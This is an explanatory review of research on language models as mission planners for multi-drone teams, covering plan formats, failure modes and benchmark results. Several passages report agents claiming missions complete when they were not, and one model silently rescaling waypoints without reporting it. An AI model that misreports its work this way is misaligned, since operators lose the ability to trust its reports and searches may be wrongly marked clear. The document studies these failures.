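# Language models as high-level planners for drone teams: unreliable plans, checks and fallbacks

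## What does the language model decide, and what is left to conventional control?

A drone team is a group of uncrewed aircraft that one operator or a small crew supervises. Such teams map wildfires, search for missing people and inspect infrastructure. Each extra drone shortens the mission but adds work, because every aircraft needs a route and somebody has to watch its video feed. The planner decides which drone does which task, and in what order. Traditionally, the planner has been an optimisation program or a person with a map. In the last few years, researchers have also tried large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can turn an operator's typed or spoken sentence into written assignments for several aircraft.

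Planning for teams is still a small part of this research. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) sorted 74 papers on UAVs (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones) by the job the language model did. Eleven covered planning for several drones and 29 for one, so much of the evidence about language models as drone planners comes from single aircraft.

### From a sentence to the motors

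An operator with four drones might type "search these three sectors and report any people". *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pipeline for handling such a request, which turns the mission description into a list of tasks, assigns the tasks to drones, plans paths, and sets a schedule before the drones fly.

Language models usually interpret the request and then divide it into tasks. Interpreting it means turning "these" into three polygons on a map, "people" into a category that an image detector can recognise, and "report" into a message with a position and a picture. The tasks are then to cover the three areas, run the detector throughout, and send a message each time it detects someone.

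The next layer is task allocation, which Han and colleagues write as a table of zeros and ones, where x_ij = 1 if drone i serves task j. Four drones and three sectors give twelve entries, and a usable table has to account for the half-empty battery on drone three and the missing thermal camera on drone four. Designers disagree most about this layer. *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which the language model picks the drones itself, based on their position, battery level and status. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), the model marks places worth inspecting on an aerial map, and a fixed routine divides them among the drones. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026), the model only turns speech into a structured command, and deterministic algorithms allocate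 the tasks.

Once tasks are allocated, conventional control, meaning software that runs fixed algorithms, nearly always does the rest. Path planning turns "drone two, sector B" into a series of waypoints that covers the ground and avoids the radio mast. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UAVs Meet LLMs*, list the standard methods, including A\*, which searches a grid or network for the route that minimises a chosen quantity, such as distance, and rapidly-exploring random trees, which grow branching trial paths through open space until one reaches the goal. Collision avoidance requires every pair of drones i and k to stay at least a minimum distance d_min apart at every moment t: ‖q_i(t) − q_k(t)‖ ≥ d_min. Giving each drone its own sector helps, but the drones must also keep this distance on the way out and back, when two flying head-on at 6 metres per second each would close the gap between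 them by 12 metres every second.

The lowest layer of control belongs to the autopilot, the software on each aircraft that keeps it upright and carries out commands. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show the usual arrangement, a cascade of controllers in which each one sets the target for the next. According to ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control*, one inner controller converts the difference between the wanted and actual tilt into a wanted rate of rotation, and a second converts the error in that rate into a motor command. These steps run 400 times a second on a Pixhawk, a common flight-control board. PX4's innermost controller runs 800 times a second by default, according to *Overview of multicopter control from sensors to motors* (Grob and Bresciani, 2020).

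Language models work much more slowly. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, put the model at the mission-planning layer, where decisions take seconds. Sautenkov and colleagues measured median times of 135 to 180 seconds for a whole mission's model work, depending on the model, though these totals also include simulating the flight and running the image checks. If a single reply takes five seconds, a drone cruising at 6 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time, and the Pixhawk makes 2,000 attitude corrections.

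This gap is the main reason for the layering. The stabilising loops run on board without the model or the radio link, so they keep the aircraft level and under control when a reply is slow or the connection drops. They do not stop the aircraft from flying to the wrong place.

### The aircraft's side of the interface

PX4 and ArduPilot are the two most widely used open-source autopilots. Both speak MAVLink, a lightweight messaging protocol that Lorenz Meier first released in 2009. A ground station or companion computer sends commands over MAVLink (arm, take off, go to this coordinate), and the aircraft sends back its position, battery level and flight mode. A planner that produces MAVLink commands can therefore work with most drones that run open-source autopilots, whoever built the airframe.

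Autopilots also have their own limits, which apply whatever the planner's output. One is a geofence, which PX4's *Geofence* page defines as a virtual boundary on where the vehicle can travel. It may be a simple cylinder around the take-off point or a set of polygons and circles, some to stay inside and some to stay out of. If the drone breaches the geofence, the autopilot may only issue a warning, but more commonly it starts a return-to-launch. In the usual version for multicopters, which PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* describes, the drone climbs above any expected obstacle, flies to its home position or a nearer pre-set rally point, and lands. Return-to-launch is one kind of failsafe, a fixed action that a single aircraft takes when something goes wrong.

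Researchers mostly test planners in simulation, and simulators differ a good deal in how much they include. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the real autopilot code runs on an ordinary computer. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* feeds that code sensor readings from a simulated flight model, so the autopilot applies the same flight modes and refuses the same commands as it would on the aircraft. Simpler simulators leave out the autopilot. Sautenkov and colleagues ran their missions on a flight model without wind, batteries or obstacles, which would not have revealed that a plan would drain a battery halfway home.

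### What the model writes

A language model produces text, which other software must convert into flight commands. The format of the text determines the range of actions the model can specify and how easily other software can inspect them. Four formats are common.

Program code gives the model the most freedom. The model writes a script, which can include loops and conditions, and a computer runs it. Instructions such as "Search sector A; if anyone turns up, send the nearest drone to circle and let the others carry on" are easy to write this way. But code can do things nobody asked for. In an early prototype of UAV-SwarmAgent, the model wrote its own routing code, and one model silently rescaled the waypoint coordinates before sending the drones out, which shifted every route. Sautenkov and colleagues then moved the geometry into a fixed tool. Their model still writes short Python programs,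 but these now allocate routes through a single call to that tool.

A typed plan gives up most of that freedom. It follows a fixed machine-readable format whose allowed actions and fields the designers define in advance. Ameri and colleagues reduce each command to an intent, a target, optional parameters and a confidence score between 0 and 1. There are thirteen permitted intents, and the target has to be one of five named drones, one of three named teams, or all drones. One piece of the sector search would come out roughly like this:

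```
{"intent": "SURVEY", "target": "drone two",
 "parameters": ["sector B"], "confidence": 0.9}
```

A request for "drone nine" is invalid in this format, so software can catch it by looking the name up in a list. But the format also cannot express the conditional order about the nearest drone, because it allows only a sequence of commands, with no "if".

With tool calls, the model chooses from a list of functions and fills in their arguments. Ramos Silva and Burke provide 98 functions, covering commands, telemetry, missions and safety. The descriptions alone add about 22,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) to every request. They included an explicit "wait" tool because, without one, a model will order take-off and then immediately order forward flight, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height.

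The remaining format is a formal specification that the model hands to a solver. Here the model states what a good plan must satisfy, and conventional software finds one. Signal temporal logic is a notation for such statements: F[0,600] means "at some point in the next 600 seconds" and G[0,600] means "throughout the next 600 seconds". Reaching sectors A, B and C within ten minutes while staying out of no-fly zone N becomes

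F[0,600] A ∧ F[0,600] B ∧ F[0,600] C ∧ G[0,600] ¬N

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports an outdoor test in which one real drone was instructed to search several regions within a time window and avoid all no-fly zones. Translation and planning took place off the aircraft, which received the result by radio and finished its patrol in time. For allocation, the specification can be an optimisation problem instead. *Towards Efficient Low Altitude Sensing* (2026) cites LiP-LLM, which combines a language model with linear programming, and a 2025 method in which the model constructs a mixed-integer linear program, where some variables must be whole numbers, like the zeros and ones of the assignment table. A solver respects every limit in the specification, but it cannot detect a limit that the model left out in translation.

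### One plan, or a decision after every action

The other big design choice is how often to call the model. A single-pass design calls it once per request. *PEACE* (2026) does this for one drone in simulation. The model receives the request, the drone's state and a description of its surroundings, and returns a line of reasoning followed by an ordered list of tool calls. Before the drone acts on the list, it is examined by a checker, which is software outside the planner that can reject a plan. This approach is quick and produces a complete plan to inspect, but it sets the plan before the drone has seen anything.

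ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is the standard alternative. The model writes a little reasoning, takes one action, and then runs again with the result added to its input. If drone two reports smoke over sector B, the next call can send it by another route. Changing a plan during a mission is called replanning, and the loop makes it part of normal operation.

The tests of Zhang and colleagues show why a loop can be hard to avoid. In their simulator, a drone can see a target or obstacle only within its sensing radius, so an agent cannot name most of them at the start. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a command can succeed while the task fails. A drone may reach its waypoint and still be too far away to see the person it went to look for, and the agent can learn this only from a new observation.

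Loops are slow, though, because twenty actions at five seconds each add up to 100 seconds of waiting, during which the drones hover or keep flying. They also work poorly on long flights. Ramos Silva and Burke found that models check on a flight too rarely, and for long missions their server uploads all the waypoints to the autopilot and leaves the model to monitor. In a compromise used by Zhang and colleagues, the model plans a short sequence, executes a few actions, observes again, and compares the result with the expected one before continuing.

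Ramos Silva and Burke reviewed 22 earlier systems and found that twelve used the model once per instruction, without a loop. Eight kept it in a loop. Of those eight, five parsed free text or fixed records, and three used structured tool calls.

### Why use a language model at all?

Task allocation was a mature subject long before language models, and its methods have properties that no language model offers. Exact optimisation finds the best assignment under the stated limits and can prove that no better one exists, but large problems are difficult to solve this way. If each task goes to one drone, N drones and M tasks allow N^M assignments. That is 64 for four drones and three sectors, but a 148-digit number for 30 drones and 100 targets, the upper end of the scenarios in MultiUAV-Plat. Solvers rule out most of these assignments without examining them, but running time can still rise steeply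 as the problem grows.

In an auction, each drone computes how much time or energy a task would take and bids accordingly, and the best bid wins. The drones can run the auction among themselves, without a central computer. Heuristics are rules of thumb that give a decent answer fast. A typical one, used in UAV-SwarmAgent, goes through the waypoints starting with the farthest from base and assigns each to the drone whose round trip would be shortest with that point added. Each drone then visits its points in nearest-neighbour order. Some newer allocators learn their rules from simulated missions.

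All of these start from a problem that someone has already formulated. Han and colleagues give a general form, a weighted sum of mission time, energy, delay, risk, communication cost and privacy loss, minus the quality of service. Someone must choose the seven weights and set the limits on speed, separation, battery and airspace. An expert can do this well for a delivery network that runs every day. It is much harder during a flood search, when the operator adds that the missing man walks with a stick, that he was last seen near the river, and that the fire brigade has just strung a cable across sector C. The optimiser has no variables for these facts. A language model can turn the first two into a priority for the flat ground by the river and the third into an area to avoid, without anyone rewriting the optimiser.

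Emami, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted UAV Operations and Communications*, take this argument furthest. They argue that conventional optimisation adapts too poorly to fast-changing conditions, whereas a language model can adjust to new instructions in its prompt without retraining. They also expect it to handle the combinatorial side of planning for many drones by breaking a mission into parts. The claim about adapting is persuasive, but the one about combinatorial planning is doubtful. Once the mission is broken up, something still has to compute which drone should fly where, and a routine like the one in UAV-SwarmAgent does that consistently and takes little compute. Han and colleagues take the more modest view that the language model is an interface to the optimiser and does not replace it.

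Developers seem to lean the same way. Chen and colleagues surveyed 52 of them in 15 countries, and 82.7% preferred a hybrid arrangement, in which the model assists on board, to direct control by the model. Thirty-one had never tried to use a language model in a drone project. The most common reason, given by about 17 of them, was that existing technology already met the project's requirements. That is a good reason when a drone team surveys the same fields every week.

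## How do plans go wrong?

When an optimiser cannot satisfy its constraints, it normally reports that no solution exists, but a language model may write a plan anyway. The bad plan reads just like a good one. Han and colleagues warn of output that sounds coherent but that no drone could carry out.

A hallucinated plan relies on something that does not exist, such as a drone, target, command or constraint. An infeasible plan uses only real elements, but the drones cannot carry it out within their limits. A plan can avoid both problems and still leave out a sector or send a drone to where the smoke was a minute ago. Most documented cases come from simulation, and several involve ground robots, which can stop when something looks wrong, while a drone has to keep flying or find somewhere to land.

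### Invented elements

*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu et al., 2026) measured how often a planner invents actions. In its simulation, a quadcopter searched for a victim and a small rover drove to the position the quadcopter found. When the prompt did not list the robots' skills, only 51% of the planned actions matched a real skill. With the list, 96% did. A planner that has never seen the command names can only guess at them, so the low figure is not very alarming.

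However, the extra information changed the errors and made them harder to spot. In a second test, with a humanoid and a four-legged robot behind mock interfaces, the request was to carry a red cube to the "rooftop helipad", which was not on the map. With no information, the model invented a skill. With a list of skills, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination. With the full register of skills, places and rules, it sent the robot to "dropoff", a real place that nobody had asked for. Liu and colleagues call this retrieval-induced substitution. Software that checks whether the names in a plan are on a list would reject the first two plans but accept the third.

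Models also invent numbers. In one of the rover tests, the drone detected the victim but transmitted a corrupted position. The planner pieced together an approximate position from the surrounding text and ordered the rover there.

A less obvious error is a constraint that the model invents. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) covers four small open models that turned spoken-style commands into navigation rules for a mobile robot. Forty wrong sets of rules passed the acceptance checks, and 25 of them included an area to cross or avoid that nobody had requested. Of the newest model's accepted rules, 2.1% were wrong, compared with 15.7% for the oldest model. An extra no-go area can close the only route or force a detour, which uses more of a drone's battery.

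### Misread maps and coordinates

The clearest drone case comes from the UAV-SwarmAgent prototype, in which one planning model rescaled its waypoints without reporting it, shifting every route. The system fits each aerial map into a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, marks points on that grid, and software converts them back into pixels on the original map, where one pixel represents 1.35 metres on the ground. The rescaled waypoints still looked like ordinary coordinates.

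Even a small scaling error can ruin a search. If the model had stretched the coordinates by 10%, a house 1,000 metres from the map's origin would get a waypoint 100 metres too far out. The simulated camera covers a square about 170 metres wide, or 85 metres to either side of the drone, so the drone could fly its whole route without photographing the house.

The fixed tool that Sautenkov and colleagues then added also simulates the flight and hands over to the agents on the drones, so the fleet handles a given set of waypoints the same way whichever model is planning.

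The tool cannot repair a badly chosen waypoint, though. In five of the 11 missions that failed in the later tests, the model had placed no waypoint near the incident, so no drone flew over it. Those missions used at most 12 of the 15 waypoints allowed, and Sautenkov and colleagues suggest asking the model for more. Their software also rejects answers in which several supposed buildings are equally spaced along one axis of the image, because the model probably hallucinated them.

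Spatial mistakes occur in more than one system. *MM-UAVBench* (2025), a test of models that read drone imagery, found that the models match flat layouts to three-dimensional scenes incorrectly and so misjudge where the drones are and what area they cover together. A planner with that weakness might treat two overlapping camera views as separate areas and leave a gap elsewhere. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler error with simulated ground robots. The operator asked for a column, but the model spaced the followers along the sideways axis, so the robots formed a line abreast.

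### Broken limits

Battery failures are often discussed, but measured cases are hard to find. This is partly because UAV-SwarmAgent's simulator does not model batteries, and MultiUAV-Plat resets them before each new task.

A plan can include an instruction that looks reasonable but that a drone lacks the battery to complete. Suppose a model assigns drone three to search sector B. The drone has half a battery left, enough for 600 seconds, and cruises at 6 metres per second, so it can fly 3,600 metres. The sector is a square 300 metres on a side, 900 metres from base, and the drone's camera covers a strip 50 metres wide. Searching it takes six passes of 300 metres and five sidesteps of 50 metres, or 2,050 metres in all. The trip out and back adds 1,800 metres, bringing the total to 3,850. The battery would therefore run out 250 metres from base, even without allowing for wind or a reserve.

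Plans that ignore a drone's sensor limits are harder to catch. If the planner sends drone four, which has no thermal camera, to look for a missing person at night, the drone will fly the route and land safely with useless pictures, without setting off an alarm.

Plans can also breach airspace limits because the operator asked for a forbidden destination. Liu and colleagues tested two requests for destinations outside the permitted area. The planner copied the forbidden destination into its plan every time, even when the prompt stated the boundary. Without a check on execution, the rover kept heading for it until the mission timed out after 300 seconds. The planner was following the request, but an operator who has misremembered the boundary needs it to flag the conflict.

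### Gaps, clashes and the wrong order

Some faults appear only when the drones' assignments are considered together. Tuzov and colleagues found plans that sent a second robot to a pickup already assigned to another, though each assignment was valid by itself. Two deliveries to one address can also send both carriers to the same coordinates, where ground robots block each other and drones hovering at the same height would collide.

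Omissions are at least as important. On the hardest MultiUAV-Plat tasks, Zhang and colleagues often saw an agent complete much of the mission but miss one required pairing of drone and target, or one condition that applied to the whole fleet. A MultiUAV-Plat task can have up to 39 conditions, so small error rates compound. If a team met each condition 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it would meet all of 20 conditions only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

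A plan can fail by putting steps in the wrong order when one machine depends on another. For example, the rover should not leave before the drone has found the victim. When the planner had neither a skill list nor the workflow rules, 70% of its plans broke an ordering rule like this. In the drone–rover test, adding the skill list alone removed the problem. With the humanoid and the four-legged robot, three of 20 plans still broke a rule even though the prompt stated the rules.

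A plan with its steps in the correct order can also fail in flight. *PEACE* found that in composite missions, an undetected failure in one step can make later steps fail. For example, if the detector misses a parked car, a drone told to "fly to the car, then photograph it" may photograph empty tarmac.

### Plans that arrive late and tasks that end early

A plan can be out of date by the time it is ready, because conditions change while the model is planning. In *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for drone swarms, it took an average of 34 seconds to turn a command into coordinates for three drones, and 50 seconds for a larger swarm. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 metres in 50 seconds, which may be enough to leave the area that the plan covers. Designs that plan once are the most at risk. *PEACE*, for example, replans only after one of its actions has failed, even if a target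 has already moved or an obstacle has appeared.

Calling the model again after every action helps only if the model uses the new information it receives. *STT-Arena* (2026) tests tool-using agents in general, on tasks whose conditions change partway through. A dominant failure was continuing with the old plan and repeating nearly the same call, such as retrying a route after it had been blocked. Another agent mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried to fix the wrong problem. The drone equivalent would be repeatedly resending a waypoint inside a newly closed zone.

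Agents also stop too soon. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) ran ten simulated drones on ArduPilot and wrote corrective prompts for recurring failures. In some runs the model treated a task as complete without reading the drones' state. In others it tried to end the mission with drones still flying, or on the ground with their motors armed.

Better planning does not necessarily prevent premature claims of completion. The structured agent that Zhang and colleagues built beat a plain ReAct loop on most movement checks, but with one strong model it did slightly worse on the check of whether an area had been fully searched. They list premature claims of completion as a problem still to be fixed. Tuzov and colleagues also logged the message "All agents arrived" while one robot was still at its starting position, because a replan had dropped it from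 the list. In a search for a missing person, this kind of error could be worse than a crash because it is less obvious, and a sector wrongly marked as clear may not be searched again.

### Where the errors come from

The first cause is that a language model has no built-in model of flight. Whether drone three can search sector B depends on distance, speed, wind, power use and reserve. Han and colleagues point out that language models do not represent propulsion energy, wind or collision avoidance precisely enough for flight. A model can do the battery calculation above if the prompt contains the numbers, or it can call a tool to do it, but it can also assign the drone without doing either.

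A model can collect all the data it needs and still make the wrong decision. One mission in Iannoli and colleagues' tests used a simple rule, which was to irrigate if average humidity was at or below 57% or if the temperature was at least 30 °C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in most runs but still often chose wrongly. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it should not have, and DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to irrigate when it should have.

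The second cause is that the model works only from its training and its context, the text and images it has been given. If nobody states in the prompt that there is no thermal camera, the model cannot take that into account. Other facts cannot be included because they do not exist yet. As Liu and colleagues observe, the rover has no destination until the drone finds the victim.

Long missions place further demands on the model's context. Ramos Silva and Burke found that leading models flew short, single-command missions well but failed on multi-step ones. The starting point, the legs and the test for completion existed only in the model's context. The server's tools reported on "the mission" when they were tracking only one leg of it, and the models relied on those reports. The interface therefore caused some of the failures, and a better model would not necessarily have avoided them.

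The third cause is that a team's constraints depend on each other. If n drones take n tasks, one each, there are n! possible assignments (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). That is 6 for three drones and 3,628,800 for ten.

Assigning tasks to drones is hard mainly because one choice can affect another, not because there are so many possible assignments. If every pairing of drone and task had a fixed score and the scores simply added up, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, could find the best assignment without trying them all. But suppose the planner swaps drones one and two to save battery. Drone two's new route may now cross drone three's, making drone three's unchanged orders unsafe, and drone one may no longer be in position to relay the radio signal from sector C. Ten drones also make 45 pairs that must stay apart. Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of agent and model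 on the three kinds of scenario in MultiUAV-Plat. Every combination did worst on the kind built around assigning many targets to many drones, although the drones' limited view of the targets probably contributed.

A model that writes such a plan from top to bottom can make a choice on the first line that leaves no good option for the last. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can go back and try something else. How much this helps is now the main question in an older argument.

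### Can language models plan at all?

For several years, the usual view was that language models could not plan. PlanBench, a benchmark from the early 2020s, tested them on formal planning problems such as Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks into a given order. The Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps, yet the models of the time failed many of them. Sceptics concluded that the models were matching patterns in text and could not reason through a chain of actions. Based on that view, the LLM-Modulo proposal has a language model suggest plans and external checkers judge them.

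The results have changed a great deal since then. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from a recent international planning competition. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools and received each problem in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and what each action does. Three classical planners had 30 minutes for each of the same tasks. In a second round, the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

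| Planner | Solved, of 360 | Solved with names scrambled | Rovers domain, of 45 (normal names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 16 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 | 34 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 | 31 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the strongest classical planner and solved almost as many tasks when the names were scrambled. Its written reasoning showed that it often still recognised four of the eight domains, so memory of similar problems may have helped. But in the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total. Some models now come close to solving all of PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four of PlanBench's problem sets, with or without help from formal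 planning software. GPT-5.4 still did much worse without that software.

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, and newer models have probably improved further, but these tests don't show that they can plan for a drone team. The models were given a correct description of every object, rule and goal, which removes most of the errors described above. Any valid plan counted, however long. Corrêa and colleagues leave open the harder versions, in which the plan must be the best one, keep to a timetable or manage quantities. Timetables and quantities matter for drone missions, which usually have a deadline and always have limited battery charge.

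In Rovers, about the closest domain in the set to a drone team, several vehicles with different instruments collect samples and pictures and send back the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 Rovers tasks, fewer than half as many as LAMA. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

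When a classical planner fails, it usually returns no plan, but a language model can return one that doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every model-written plan through VAL, a program that checks each step against the rules, and discarded the invalid ones. LLM-Modulo had recommended nearly the same approach when the models were much weaker.

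## How often do models complete multi-drone missions in tests?

In the broadest test so far, the best agent completed about 70% of its tasks, but only a little over half of those that needed several drones to work together. In other tests, success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the model, the mission and how the researchers defined success. Routine flights with one drone are much easier. Most of the models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested in simulation completed take-off, waypoint, survey and return-to-launch missions nearly every time.

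### 1,500 tasks with hidden checks

The 70% figure comes from MultiUAV-Plat, the simulator and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built. It has 1,500 tasks, split into 75 sessions of 20. Each session is a separate world with its own obstacles, 3 to 30 drones and 3 to 100 targets. A third of the sessions centre on searching areas, a third on assigning point targets to drones, and a third on a mix of both. Any session can also include routine jobs such as taking a photograph or landing.

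The agent receives each task as an ordinary sentence. It can look up the state of its own drones, but it has to find the targets and obstacles by flying near them. When it has finished, the platform checks the state of the simulated world against conditions that the agent never sees. There are 9,396 of these checks, with a median of four per task. For example, the platform may check whether a certain drone visited a certain position or whether a target appears in a photograph.

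Zhang and colleagues compared a plain ReAct loop with their own agent, Agent4Drone. Agent4Drone combines the short, checked bursts of action described earlier with a shared record of what the drones have seen and done. With ByteDance's doubao-2-pro model, ReAct passed 30.6% of the tasks and Agent4Drone passed 57.9%. With the stronger deepseek-v4-pro, ReAct passed 63.6% and Agent4Drone passed 70.3%.

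The averages hide large differences between kinds of task:

| Tasks passed, % | ReAct, doubao-2-pro | Agent4Drone, doubao-2-pro | ReAct, deepseek-v4-pro | Agent4Drone, deepseek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations (146 tasks) | 79 | 94 | 87 | 98 |
| Delivery (73) | 48 | 92 | 86 | 97 |
| Navigation (339) | 32 | 65 | 62 | 75 |
| Search (396) | 24 | 54 | 70 | 70 |
| Multi-drone coordination (514) | 17 | 40 | 48 | 54 |
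| All tasks in target-assignment sessions (500) | 27 | 45 | 46 | 56 |

The last row overlaps with the others because it groups tasks by session rather than type. Basic operations and deliveries are close to solved. Coordination is the main reason to have a planner for a team, but it is the weakest category in every column and makes up more than a third of the benchmark.

### Mostly finished is still failed

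With deepseek-v4-pro, Agent4Drone passed 70% of the tasks and met an average of 85% of the checks in each task. The second figure is higher because it includes partial success on failed tasks. The agent met at least one check in 353 of the 446 tasks it failed. If it met every check in the tasks it passed, it met about half the checks in the failed tasks on average.

Suppose five drones have to form a line and one stays on the ground. Four of the five position checks pass, so the mission scores 80% even though the line is incomplete. How much this matters depends on the mission. A crop survey that is four-fifths complete is still useful, and someone can fly the rest tomorrow, but a chain of radio relays with one drone missing may carry no signal. The strict pass rate, which counts only missions that pass every check, is the safer figure when people will act as though the job is done.

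The individual checks also show where missions fail. With the same agent and model, drones flew the required distance in the required direction in 99% of the movement checks, but the right target appeared in the photograph in only 52% of the photo checks. Getting the right drone to the right object, with its camera pointed at it, is still a problem in this simulator.

Even these pass rates probably overstate how well the agents would do in the field, because both had help that a field mission may lack. They could check with the platform whether a task had passed and try again if it had not. The platform did not reveal the hidden conditions, but learning that a task is unfinished helps an agent that tends to stop early. In a real search, nobody knows in advance whether there is a missing person in sector B, so the planner cannot get a signal that its drones have flown past one. Zhang and colleagues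 did not test the agents without this feedback, so its contribution is unknown. Resetting the batteries between tasks also helps, because a wasteful route never leaves the drones with less charge for the next task.

### Ten drones on real autopilot code

Iannoli and colleagues tested fewer missions but simulated the drones more realistically. Each of the ten drones ran the ArduPilot autopilot in software-in-the-loop simulation, and the language model controlled them through tool calls. Six models attempted four missions ten times each, for a total of 240 runs. The study, Web-of-Drones, is named after its interface, which presents every drone and sensor to the model in the same standard web format.

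In two of the missions, the drones had to cover a 400 by 300 metre rectangle with their cameras. The model could call a planning tool in one of these, but had to work out the positions itself in the other. In the third mission, the drones had to form a star without colliding. In the fourth, they had to fly within range of four ground sensors, collect the readings and decide whether to irrigate.

| Successful runs out of 10 | Coverage with planning tool | Coverage without tool (easier criterion) | Star formation | Irrigation |
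|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sixth model, Qwen3 8B, is small enough to run on a good desktop computer. It formed the star twice, never completed the irrigation mission, and barely managed coverage even with the tool.

In a set of only ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 50% will succeed three or fewer times, or seven or more, about a third of the time. GPT-5.2's one-run lead over GLM 4.7 in the star formation therefore means very little, but the gap between GLM 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 is too wide to be luck. Some models had extra tools, such as one that waits until every drone has landed, so the table compares combinations of model and software.

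#### The missing planning tool

GPT-5.2 succeeded in two runs with the planning tool and in ten out of ten without it, but the definition of success also changed. With the tool, the drones had to reach every planned position, then land and switch off their motors, without a collision. Without it, a run counted if at least one drone took off and later landed inside the rectangle, again without a collision, so a run could succeed with most of the field unphotographed. Iannoli and colleagues take the difference in scores as a sign that the model used the tool badly. They may be right, but these results cannot show that GPT-5.2 covers an area better without the tool.

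The drops in score are more informative because the second test was easier to pass. Grok 4.1 Fast went from seven successes to none and GLM 4.7 from ten to seven, so the tool helped these two models.

It divides the rectangle into a grid of roughly square cells, assigns each drone to the centre of one, and sets the height so that the circle seen by the camera reaches the cell's corners. If r is half the cell's diagonal and FOV is the camera's angle of view, the height is r / tan(FOV/2). For a cell 100 metres square and a 90-degree camera, the height is about 71 metres. So when GLM 4.7 scored ten out of ten, conventional software had decided where every drone should go, and the model requested that plan and carried it out. This is a good result for a hybrid system, but it is weak evidence that the model can allocate tasks itself.

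#### A formation designed to cause trouble

Conventional software also assigned the drones to their places in the star in the formation test. Iannoli and colleagues deliberately had it maximise the total distance flown, where a sensible allocator would minimise it. This made the drones' paths more likely to cross, and their final places were only five metres apart.

The best model formed the star in six runs out of ten under these conditions. This is a stress test of coordinated movement, and it would probably do better with a normal assignment. GPT-5.2 had three collisions over its ten runs and GLM 4.7 had two. The drones directed by Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely collided but never formed the star. A low collision count is not evidence of good planning, because drones that don't reach the formation have less chance to hit each other.

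#### Failing to land

Many runs failed at the very end. In the coverage mission, GPT-5.2 repeatedly flew the drones to their planned positions but then did not land and disarm them all (disarming locks the motors off). Grok 4.1 Fast reached the positions in all ten runs but finished properly in only seven. In the irrigation mission, GLM 4.7 collected every reading and made the right decision in all ten runs, but failed one because it stopped before the drones were safely on the ground.

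These failures happened despite the corrective prompts described earlier. A fixed routine that orders every airborne drone home would probably have saved many of these runs, because landing the fleet requires no understanding of the mission.

### Better models or better software?

Zhang and colleagues ran both agents with both models on MultiUAV-Plat, so its results most clearly separate the effect of the model from that of the agent. Starting from the ReAct loop with doubao-2-pro, switching the model to deepseek-v4-pro raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points, while switching the agent to Agent4Drone raised it by 27. Making both changes raised it by 40 points, less than the sum of 60, presumably because a stronger model and a more careful agent avoid many of the same mistakes.

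Agent4Drone's advantage over ReAct shrank to 6.7 points with the stronger model, deepseek-v4-pro, and became less reliable. With doubao-2-pro, Agent4Drone passed 441 tasks that ReAct had failed and failed only 31 that ReAct had passed. With deepseek-v4-pro, the figures were 211 and 111. Some of those 111 losses may be chance, since a language model can act differently on two attempts at the same task and each combination was run only once. But the stronger model also passed one of the checks for whether the team had reached a target only 85% of the time under Agent4Drone, compared with 93% under ReAct. A fixed workflow can apparently hinder a model that would have succeeded without it.

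Agent4Drone has six parts, including memory, planning and verification. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested it with individual parts removed, so the results don't show which parts account for its performance.

Agent4Drone passed 69.6% of the 1,500 tasks with deepseek-v4-flash, only ten fewer tasks than with the heavier deepseek-v4-pro. The full run with deepseek-v4-pro cost about 60 US dollars, or 4 cents a task. Delay is a more serious problem than cost. The run took more than 35,000 requests, about 23 per task. If each request took five seconds, the average task would involve nearly two minutes of waiting.

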